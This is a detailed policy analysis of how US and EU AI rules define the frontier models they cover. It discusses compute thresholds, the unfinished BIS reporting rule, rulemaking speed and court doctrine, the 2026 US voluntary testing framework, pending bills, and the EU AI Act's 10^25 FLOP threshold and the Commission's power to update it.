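The most direct trigger is a model's dangerous capabilities. The law would apply to any model that can do certain things, regardless of how much compute the developer used or how much money it has. Such a test can still go out of date. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 tied its performance test to what a 10^26 model could do in 2024, as measured by benchmarks in common use. At g = 3, a model trained with less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP would have met that standard by 2027, so a test intended to catch dangerous exceptions would have covered many ordinary models. The benchmarks also go out of date, as METR found with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

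Timing is a deeper problem, because somebody has to test a model before anyone can know whether the law covers it, and a company not yet covered has no duty to test. Heim and Koessler rule out capability tests as a first filter because they are too difficult and come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Worse, if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has an incentive not to look. The public now depends largely on AI developers to investigate their own models, so a law that discouraged this would leave everyone knowing less. The incentive is weaker if an independent body runs the tests, and weaker still if every company above a simple size threshold has to submit to them, but then compute or spending would again serve as the first filter.

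Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to leave the definition to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. CAISI would consult the private sector, base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address, and update it regularly. This has clear advantages over a number in a statute, because CAISI's staff test models and are more likely than a congressional committee to notice that a definition has stopped working. A single federal definition could also keep states from adopting different ones. But Maldonado wants the category to stay small and to cover models whose capabilities create exceptional risks, and it can't do both once many models have such capabilities. CAISI would then have to decide whether to cover all of those models or only the most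 advanced, under pressure from the companies it is required to consult.

CAISI's definition would also need legal force. Bullock and colleagues favour having Congress put a general definition in the statute and an agency write and update the technical one. Agencies can do this faster than Congress can amend a law, but opponents have more grounds for challenging an agency's rule in court than a statute. The Supreme Court has made the outcome of such challenges harder to predict by ending Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and by requiring clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A statute that specifies which metrics CAISI may use, and whether the aim is to follow the leading models or a level of danger, would be easier to defend than one that only calls for an up-to-date definition.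 The 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Department much the same job without a statute written for the purpose.

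## The US reporting rule for frontier models that was never finished

The Commerce Department had just under fifteen months to do that job. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. In between, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for export controls, proposed a rule that would have made developers report large training runs every quarter. It never issued a final version. These dates only partly support the view that law can't keep up with AI.

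### What the order required and what BIS proposed

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The Secretary also had to define, and keep updating, the technical conditions for which models and clusters had to be reported. Until the Secretary defined them, the threshold for models was 10^26 operations used in training.

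BIS met the 90-day deadline by issuing a mandatory survey instead of writing a rule. The survey went out on January 26, 2024, the 88th day, to the companies BIS had identified as building such models or planning to. BIS could require answers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information about industry's capacity to support national defense.

The rule proposed in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, would have turned this single survey into quarterly reporting. Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fill any gaps and seven days to clarify its answers. After a report, a company with nothing new to add would have had to confirm that for seven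 more quarters before it could stop reporting. Companies would not have needed permission to train or release models.

BIS changed only the conditions for clusters. The order had covered machines in a single data center with network links above 100 gigabits per second. BIS widened the definition by dropping the single-site requirement and narrowed it by raising the link speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models and deferred models trained on biological data to a separate survey. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the model threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use.

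BIS expected the number of companies covered to grow, but added that future updates might limit the increase. This suggests it was considering raising the threshold as training runs grew. The order did not specify whether the threshold should follow the leading companies or a level of danger. It also called for regular updates, but BIS wrote the 10^26 threshold into the text of the regulation with no quicker way to change it, so each update would have had to go through another slow round of proposal and comments.

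### Slow procedure or a new president?

Comments closed on October 11, 2024. Trump revoked the order 101 days later, on his first day back in office, as he had campaigned on doing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the revocation as part of Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a batch of orders. The change of government ended the rule, and a quicker comment process would not have changed Trump's mind.

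BIS's slowness mattered because an unfinished proposal was easier to drop than a final rule. The proposal also rested on the Defense Production Act and an older order delegating powers under it, so a final rule would have survived the revocation of Order 14110. The new officials could have stopped enforcing it at once, but to repeal it they would have had to write another rule and give reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. The procedures that slow an agency down therefore also help protect its finished rules from the next president. Timing would have mattered too, because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets a new Congress cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration by simple majority. A rule finished in June 2024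 would have been much safer than one finished in December.

Public comment took up very little of the time. BIS needed 317 days to publish a proposal and then accepted comments for 30, so a law abolishing public comment would have saved it one month out of fifteen. It is unclear how much of the 317 days went to drafting, to objections from other departments or to studying the survey answers.

The rule had not fallen behind the models either. The revocation removed the threshold weeks before the release of Grok 3, the first model known to exceed it. The rule might still have aged badly, because OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model whose first version came out one day after BIS published its proposal, weakened the link between training compute and capability.

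The Trump administration did not oppose every federal reporting rule. The White House's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. A large part of the standard's appeal was that it would displace conflicting state laws.

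### How an agency makes a rule, and what each step protects

An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, so it starts a rule by finding the statute that authorizes it. This leaves the basic decision about who must obey to elected legislators. BIS was using a law about the defense industry, so its notice has a little over a page on why national defense depends on AI before the list of what companies must report. A company challenging the rule could have argued that this law, written for Cold War mobilization, does not cover safety tests on a chatbot.

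Staff then draft the text, along with analyses that other statutes require. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to consider small businesses, and the Paperwork Reduction Act requires them to estimate how many hours people will spend on forms. These requirements protect those who would bear the costs and have no one in Washington to represent them. They took little work in this case. BIS certified that no small firm could afford so much compute, estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined, and reused an approval it already held for industry surveys.

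White House staff read every significant rule before the agency proposes it and again before it becomes final. A 1993 executive order gives them up to 90 days for each review, which can be extended. The review lets the president control what agencies do in his name and lets other departments object. Outsiders see little of it, so a rule can stall there without public explanation.

Publishing the proposal lets everyone read its exact wording, and the comment period lets them point out mistakes. Developers know better than BIS how they count operations during training, for example. BIS asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the storage of sensitive data and the thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the reliance on compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation. The think tank later published Maldonado's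 case for a capability-based definition. The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the usual rulemaking statute, but it requires written answers to comments and a comment period of at least 30 days, which is what BIS allowed.

The agency must then answer the significant comments in the final rule. That rule can differ from the proposal, but only in ways people could have foreseen, because otherwise the comment period would have been pointless. Anyone the rule harms can then sue, and judges ask whether the agency had the authority, followed the procedure and gave sensible reasons. The prospect of a lawsuit shapes all the earlier work, because staff are building the record that a judge will read.

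| Stage | Usual time allowed | BIS reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and first White House review | No limit on drafting; up to 90 days for review, extendable | 317 days from order to proposal |
| Public comment | 30 to 60 days | 30 days |
| Answers, second White House review, final rule | No limit on the answers; up to 90 days for review, extendable | Unfinished after 101 days |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 days, or 60 for major rules | Not reached |
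| Court challenge | Often years | Not reached |

### Is rulemaking really ossified?

One unfinished rule cannot show how slow agencies usually are, and scholars who have looked at many rules disagree about it. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, made the classic case that rulemaking had ossified in the *Duke Law Journal* in 1992, drawing on the experience of particular agencies rather than a count of rules. Judges had begun to examine agencies' reasoning closely, and presidents had added economic analysis and White House review. Agencies responded by gathering evidence against every possible objection, relying more on guidance, and leaving old rules alone because reopening one meant repeating the whole process. The reluctance to reopen old rules matters most for AI, since the pacing objection assumes that correcting a rule takes about as long as making it.

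Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, of the University of Wisconsin, tested the claim. Their 2010 study of federal rules from 1983 to 2006 found that, in most cases, extra procedures did not seem to delay rules much or make them much less likely to be issued. Their 2012 study covered the Department of the Interior's rules from 1950 to 1990, a period that begins before most of the suspect procedures existed. If McGarity was right, the department should have issued fewer rules, and more slowly, as the procedures accumulated. The Yackees found that it kept issuing many rules fairly quickly, and concluded that ossification was less serious and less widespread than most scholars believed.

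Richard Pierce, of George Washington University, answered them the same year in an article whose title began "Rulemaking Ossification Is Real". His main complaint was about their choice of rules. The Interior Department issues many routine regulations that nobody fights over. The ossification thesis concerns the small share of rules with large economic stakes and determined opponents, and an average over all rules hides them.

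Also in 2012, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published very different figures. It examined 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took more than seven years on average to develop and issue each one, with times ranging from 15 months to 19 years. GAO blamed added procedures, shifting priorities and the demanding standard of proof that courts apply to OSHA.

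These findings conflict less than they seem to. GAO chose an agency whose rules cost industry a lot of money and regularly end up in court. It also measured from when OSHA began work on a standard, while the Yackees measured from the published proposal to the final rule. The starting point makes a large difference in the BIS case, where the revocation came 131 days after the proposal but 448 days after the order. Rules that agencies never attempt are also hard to capture with either method, and McGarity would expect much of the damage there.

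The Yackees' evidence is good reason to doubt that every rule change takes years, but a frontier AI threshold would probably be one of the contested rules. Few companies would have to comply, which keeps the analysis short, but those companies have excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. They would put up little resistance if an agency raised the threshold, but lowering it to cover new companies would be more like issuing an OSHA standard.

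### What the courts let an agency change

Congress can give an agency the power to change the threshold so that it doesn't have to pass a new statute each time. Three lines of Supreme Court doctrine limit how Congress can delegate this power, and clear drafting helps under all three.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference, so judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. If Congress wrote only that a law covers "frontier models" and an agency interpreted that as anything above 10^25 FLOP, a judge could choose a different meaning. But the Court also accepted that Congress can explicitly leave a choice to an agency, for instance by directing it to define a term. The judge then checks only whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly. If the statute directs the agency to set and revise the threshold, the agency therefore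 keeps most of the flexibility that *Loper Bright* seemed to remove.

Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes the most important decisions. The Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency use an old provision to push electricity generation away from coal. Five months earlier, it had blocked OSHA's rule requiring vaccination or testing for about 84 million workers, ten weeks after OSHA issued it as an emergency measure. Acting quickly did not help OSHA, because the Court thought the agency's statute did not authorize the rule. An agency that used a general power over industrial information to license AI models would run the same risk. Requiring a few companies to file reports is a much smaller step, and BIS might well have won a challenge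 to its reporting rule.

The remaining doctrine, nondelegation, limits how much power Congress may give an agency. The statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Court has struck down laws on this ground only in 1935. Some conservative lawyers hoped the Court would revive the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a challenge to the charges that fund telephone and internet service in poor and rural areas. Congress had told the FCC to collect enough to pay for the program but had set no maximum. The Court upheld the arrangement six to three and rejected the argument that the statute needed a numerical cap. It also allowed a private company to calculate the sums because the FCC kept final authority over them.

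For AI law, this means Congress probably does not have to specify how far an agency may move a compute threshold if it states the threshold's purpose. The agency could also take technical advice from an industry body, as long as it made the decision itself. However, three justices dissented, and they could easily object to a law that told an agency only to keep a definition "up to date".

### Quicker ways to act

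Agencies can skip the usual notice and comment for "good cause", meaning that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. They often do this by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and taking comments afterward. The Defense Production Act has a similar exception for temporary rules in urgent circumstances, but BIS did not use it. Another GAO study, from 2012, found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal.

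They have drawbacks. Once companies have complied, an agency has little reason to rethink the rule, and GAO found that agencies often failed to answer comments that arrived after a rule was issued. Judges also read the exception narrowly. If they decide there was no real emergency, they can throw out the whole rule, and the agency has to start again.

Guidance is quicker still, but nobody has to follow it. An agency that punishes companies for ignoring its guidance invites a lawsuit claiming that the guidance was really a rule. BIS's survey of January 2024 was binding and took less than three months, which makes it the most successful piece of the whole episode. But a survey goes only to companies the agency already knows about, and BIS would have had to send a new one whenever it wanted fresh answers. (Export controls are exempt from notice and comment altogether.)

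Agencies can also ask developers to let them test models voluntarily. Since 2024, CAISI and its predecessor have tested models under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026).

### The voluntary framework of June 2026

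Trump's first major order on the safety of frontier models built on these agreements. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed some federal officials and led the White House to back safety measures it had resisted.

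In June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, told several agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models perform well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask for that decision, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance under this program and creates no rights enforceable in court.

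An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for review. Tillipman reports that the White House canceled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from technology leaders, and that Trump signed the shorter version twelve days later. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on LessWrong, welcomed the cut because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. A review that long would have delayed each model until its successor was nearly ready.

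The agencies finished roughly on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in early August that the framework was complete, about two months after the order. BIS had needed more than ten months just to propose its rule, and no other American rule for frontier models has moved nearly as fast as the new arrangement. The arrangement also avoids most of the problems with a compute threshold. It depends on what a model can do, so a small model trained with better methods can qualify, and nothing in the order stops the NSA director from changing the threshold whenever the tests become outdated.

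But the framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The administration did show it to some companies, but Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out. A developer that has not seen the criteria cannot tell whether its next model will qualify, point out mistakes in the criteria, or ask a judge to review the reasons for them. The rulemaking steps that the government skipped would have protected mostly the companies that were not shown the framework.

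Some of the secrecy is justified, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks officials can keep the test secret and still publish the threshold. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the length of encryption key that triggered its rules and kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, she suggests a public measure of compute or capability, updated over time, so that developers know when to expect a review. Tillipman would go further and put CAISI in charge of the public standards, with the NSA supplying the classified details.

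Observers disagree about whether the program is voluntary. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models came on June 12, ten days after the order, and led to a shutdown that lasted nineteen days by De Mooy's count. OpenAI restricted its June 26 launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a company isn't free to refuse after watching this happen to a rival. The center is a left-leaning advocacy group, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. Kristian Stout's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), published by the International Center for Law & Economics, praises the order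 for rejecting mandatory licensing but warns that its review process could become a gatekeeper that favors established companies.

Tillipman expects the pressure to come from government purchasing. An agency can favor participating companies when it awards contracts, and later make participation a condition. FedRAMP, a program for approving cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and was eventually written into statute. Her argument is persuasive for companies that want federal business, which include all the large American developers, but weaker for a foreign laboratory or a small team that publishes its weights and sells nothing.

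For those developers the program really is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Under the BIS rule, the government would have heard about a training run up to six months in advance. The 2026 framework instead gives it access shortly before release and concentrates on cyber capabilities, so a company that kept a powerful model for its own use might never have to discuss it.

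The administration has since continued to rely on promises from companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarizes a one-page accord of September 29, which Trump called self-policing. In it, six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations.

### Ninety days to write a rule

Congress could instead order an agency to write binding rules quickly, as the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would do. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. A copy from the U.S. House of Representatives dated ten days earlier covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company operating them earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would have to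 update both definitions by rule and issue a rule requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. CISA would then have to repeat both steps every year.

CISA could not do this through the ordinary procedure. Since 1993 the White House has asked agencies to allow at least 60 days for comments in most cases, which would leave 30 days for drafting, two White House reviews and a written answer to everyone who objected. Cutting the comment period to 30 days, as BIS did, would leave 60. But BIS took 317 days just to publish a proposal, even though the executive order had already supplied its thresholds and much of its wording. In 2022 Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule on reporting cyberattacks and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published the proposal in April 2024 and missed the final deadline in October 2025. The comparison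 is a little unfair because that rule affects hundreds of thousands of organizations and the bill covers only a handful of companies, but the smaller scope does not make the work thirteen or fourteen times faster.

An interim final rule could meet the deadline, but the bill does not authorize one, and judges have often refused to accept a statutory deadline alone as good cause for skipping prior comment. Adding a sentence to the bill that allows CISA to issue the first rules before taking comments would remove most of the doubt.

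If CISA missed the deadline, the law would still have a definition, because the dollar figures are in the bill itself and would apply until CISA changed them. CISA could also use the bill's emergency power to order a shutdown after a serious incident. But companies would have no duty to be able to shut a system down until CISA wrote the rule, so the government could order a shutdown that a company had never been required to prepare for. The bill also gives CISA 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut systems down, so the binding rule is due three months before the technical advice companies would need to follow it.

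Annual updates are more realistic than the first deadline but still demanding. At BIS's pace, CISA would publish each year's proposal about seven weeks before the final rule was due. The agency might just reissue the same text every year to satisfy the statute. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work affects national security, and anything else the Secretary of Homeland Security considers relevant. That is probably enough guidance after *Consumers' Research*, but it leaves open whether the definitions should cover the most advanced AI or the most dangerous.

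MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a newer bill, the American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, which would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. By contrast, under Lieu's bill, if a company appeals a shutdown order and the agency doesn't respond within five days, the appeal fails and the company must go to court. Allowing release by default puts pressure on the government to hire enough testers, but it could allow a dangerous model to be released. Commerce would also have to write regulations before any NSA reviews could begin, so the bill still depends on slow rulemaking to take effect.

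Neither bill is close to becoming law. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026) argues that the 60-vote requirement favors bipartisan proposals and names the AI Kill Switch Act among them. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so Lieu would have to reintroduce his and could then give CISA a deadline it can meet.

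## The EU's compute threshold and the Commission's power to change it

The European Union already has the kind of updating power that Lieu's bill would give CISA. Its AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change it by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments, acting through the Council, object. The Commission has held this power since August 2024 but seems never to have used it to change the threshold.

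### How general-purpose models got into the Act

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it sorted AI by use. Software that screens job applicants would have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would not. This worked for products with one purpose but badly for a model that thousands of other companies could build into all kinds of products, because no single use accounted for the model's risks.

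When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Parliament and the Council were still working on the AI Act, and EU governments had been discussing separate treatment for general-purpose models for a year. Critics often say that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise and proved that regulators are always one product cycle behind. Uuk (2026) calls this account incomplete in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had pointed out the draft's lack of rules for these models during a public consultation in August 2021. Slovenia, then chairing the Council, suggested treating them separately that November, and France developed the idea in 2022. By the end of 2022 the governments had agreed that providers should have some duties. Parliament added a tiered regime in June 2023, and the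 two sides settled the final version in December.

Uuk is defending a regime his employer lobbied for, but the dates support his main point. People noticed the gap early, and legislators agreed on how to close it about a year after ChatGPT's release. Applying the decision took longer. The new duties began in August 2025, the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, and companies whose models were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, almost five years after ChatGPT's release.

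All this adapting happened before Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in 2024, which weakens his reply. Negotiators can rewrite a draft whenever they agree to, but the pacing objection is about laws already in force. The rewrite also made the Act more likely to become outdated. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, describes the original definition of an AI system as technologically neutral and sees the compute thresholds as a significant departure from that. The 2021 draft would probably have aged more slowly, but it did not deal well with the models that worried people most.

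### What happens at 10^25 FLOP

The Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider, meaning the company that puts a model on the market, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also supply technical documentation, unless they are open-source developers in the lower tier. The upper tier, for models with "systemic risk", adds the duties on testing, security and incident reports. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

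Article 51, in the European Commission's official online text, places a model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider can contest the presumption by using evidence of the model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission may reject the argument.

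The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier by individual decision, whatever its training compute. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the training data, compute, benchmark results and the model's reach. The Commission presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes these decisions as a complement to the threshold.

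A badly placed threshold therefore does less harm than it would if compute alone decided which models the law covered. For example, outside estimates put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the Commission thought it was as capable as the leading models, it could designate that one model without changing the threshold. Lowering the threshold to include it would also cover every other model trained with that much compute.

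Rebuttal probably works better than designation, because a company whose model is wrongly covered by the threshold knows it and has a strong reason to object. A company below the threshold has no reason to volunteer, so the Commission must find the model and build the case itself. Both routes also take staff time for each model. According to Uuk, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has a little over 125 employees, including lawyers, economists and policy staff.

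### How long an update would take

Chapter XI of the Act requires the Commission to consult experts from each member state before it adopts a delegated act. The Commission also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public feedback. After adopting the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object under Article 97. Either can extend the period by another three months. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.

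Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, but doing so is hard, and neither can amend the text. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those who are absent, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. A delegated act therefore takes effect when legislators are too divided to block it, whereas changing an American statute requires Congress to agree.

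If nobody wanted to object, the whole procedure could take only weeks. A more realistic minimum is about six months: perhaps two for drafting and internal approval, one for consultation and three for objections. With an extension, it would take nine. These figures assume that the technical work is finished and the Commission has chosen a number. BIS also started with a number, and it took longer just to publish its proposal.

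Six months is fast enough to keep the threshold within a factor of ten of the right figure. To keep it within a factor of two, the Commission might have to start work on the next update almost as soon as the last one took effect, which it could just about manage.

The Commission's power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and, under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 97*, renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators of capability, but replacing compute with a test based on company spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would almost certainly need a new statute.

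Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. But the Act sets no deadline, which makes this duty hard to enforce. In 2015, in a case brought by Sweden, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had acted unlawfully by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. But that statute set a deadline, which the Commission had missed by two years. A government suing over the compute threshold would first have to persuade judges that an update had become necessary, and EU judges usually leave such technical assessments to the Commission.

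### A review without a result

The Commission has been considering updating the threshold since at least the summer of 2025. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported around then that officials would brief the member states on their plans in September. Earlier that year, the law firm Pinsent Masons had quoted a statement on the AI Office's work that said large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The statement said the threshold should change over time and the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks.

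In February 2026 the review was still pending. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, based on an internal note seen by MLex, that reviewing the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, although it was unclear whether the Commission had ruled out adopting those in 2026. This order is odd, because the less reliable compute becomes, the more the Commission will need the other criteria.

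Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April experts and governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. He pointed out that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and would become enforceable only that August.

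In late November 2026 the European Commission's online copy of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25, and there was no sign of a delegated act to change it. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) summarizes an 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where the member states coordinate their work on the Act. The meeting covered recent technical developments, AI literacy, testing schemes and prohibited practices, but the summary doesn't mention the threshold. The scientific panel is now at work, and its chair and vice-chair attended the meeting. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has supported research on how to classify general-purpose models. Neither body can change the threshold, because only the Commission can adopt the delegated act.

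Commission officials say the Act is keeping up. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission draws on the panel's recommendations, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Her staff were then reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The Commission had sent the questions in late August, within weeks of gaining the power to enforce the rules. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

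The old threshold did not prevent these inquiries, since nobody doubts that the leading companies' models are above 10^25. Waiting to change it mainly burdens providers of weaker models that have also passed it, and the small office that has to deal with them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The AI Office can do this without changing the law, but it cannot excuse the other providers from their duties. A company with a mediocre model above the threshold must still meet them or successfully rebut its classification.

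Bertuzzi describes the dispute as a conflict between adaptability and legal predictability. Companies have built compliance programs around 10^25, and some will have planned training runs to stay below it. If the threshold could change every six months, a developer might start a run outside the upper tier and finish inside it. The Commission could reduce this problem by giving notice or by exempting runs already under way, but either would slow the update.

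### Up or down?

The more basic difficulty is deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold. The Act gives more guidance on this than the 2023 US executive order did, but not enough to settle the question.

The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, so the upper tier should follow the frontier. That is a reason to raise the threshold as training runs grow, but raising it in proportion to the largest runs could exclude equally capable models. At the time of the December 2023 deal, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Half the compute of Grok 4 would be about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. On Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, a threshold at that level would have covered xAI's two largest models and no other model with a published figure, even though several rivals were at least as capable.

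Article 51 also requires the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold instead. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take less than 4 × 10^23 three years later. A threshold that low would put nearly every general-purpose model in the upper tier, because it would be close to the 10^23 at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

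Under Recital 111, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute predicts these less well than it used to, wherever the threshold is set. The Commission could keep a compute figure as a first filter and use its power to add benchmarks for doubtful cases, though it would have to update the benchmarks too.

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that only a handful of frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model has passed 10^25. Her point is weaker for a company that trains its own model from scratch, which can count the computing it pays for, than for one that builds on someone else's model and doesn't know how much compute went into it. Outsiders have the same problem. In November several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and a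 group of researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare.

### Guidelines and the code of practice

The EU has kept much of the detail of its frontier rules out of the statute, and that detail has been easier to change. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on which models the rules cover, with an annex on how to count training compute and a section on how the guidelines will change. The guidelines interpret the Act without adding to it, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

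Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final guidelines with the working paper that preceded them, shows how quickly guidelines can change. The working paper suggested that a model should count as general-purpose from about 10^22 FLOP. The final version, a few months later, raised this to 10^23 without a delegated act or any period for objections. The 10^25 threshold could not be changed so easily because it is in the statute, while this lower one is not.

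The guidelines also contain a threshold that doesn't need regular updating as models grow, because it is a ratio. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A legal update on Mondaq dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this is probably an error for 2025, the year Orrick gives. The Commission does not seem to have revised them since.

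The code of practice keeps even more detail out of the Act. Independent experts wrote it with contributions from nearly a thousand stakeholders and published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to upper-tier models. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. More than twenty companies have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Both have the same legal duties as the other companies but must show compliance in some other way for the chapters they did not sign.

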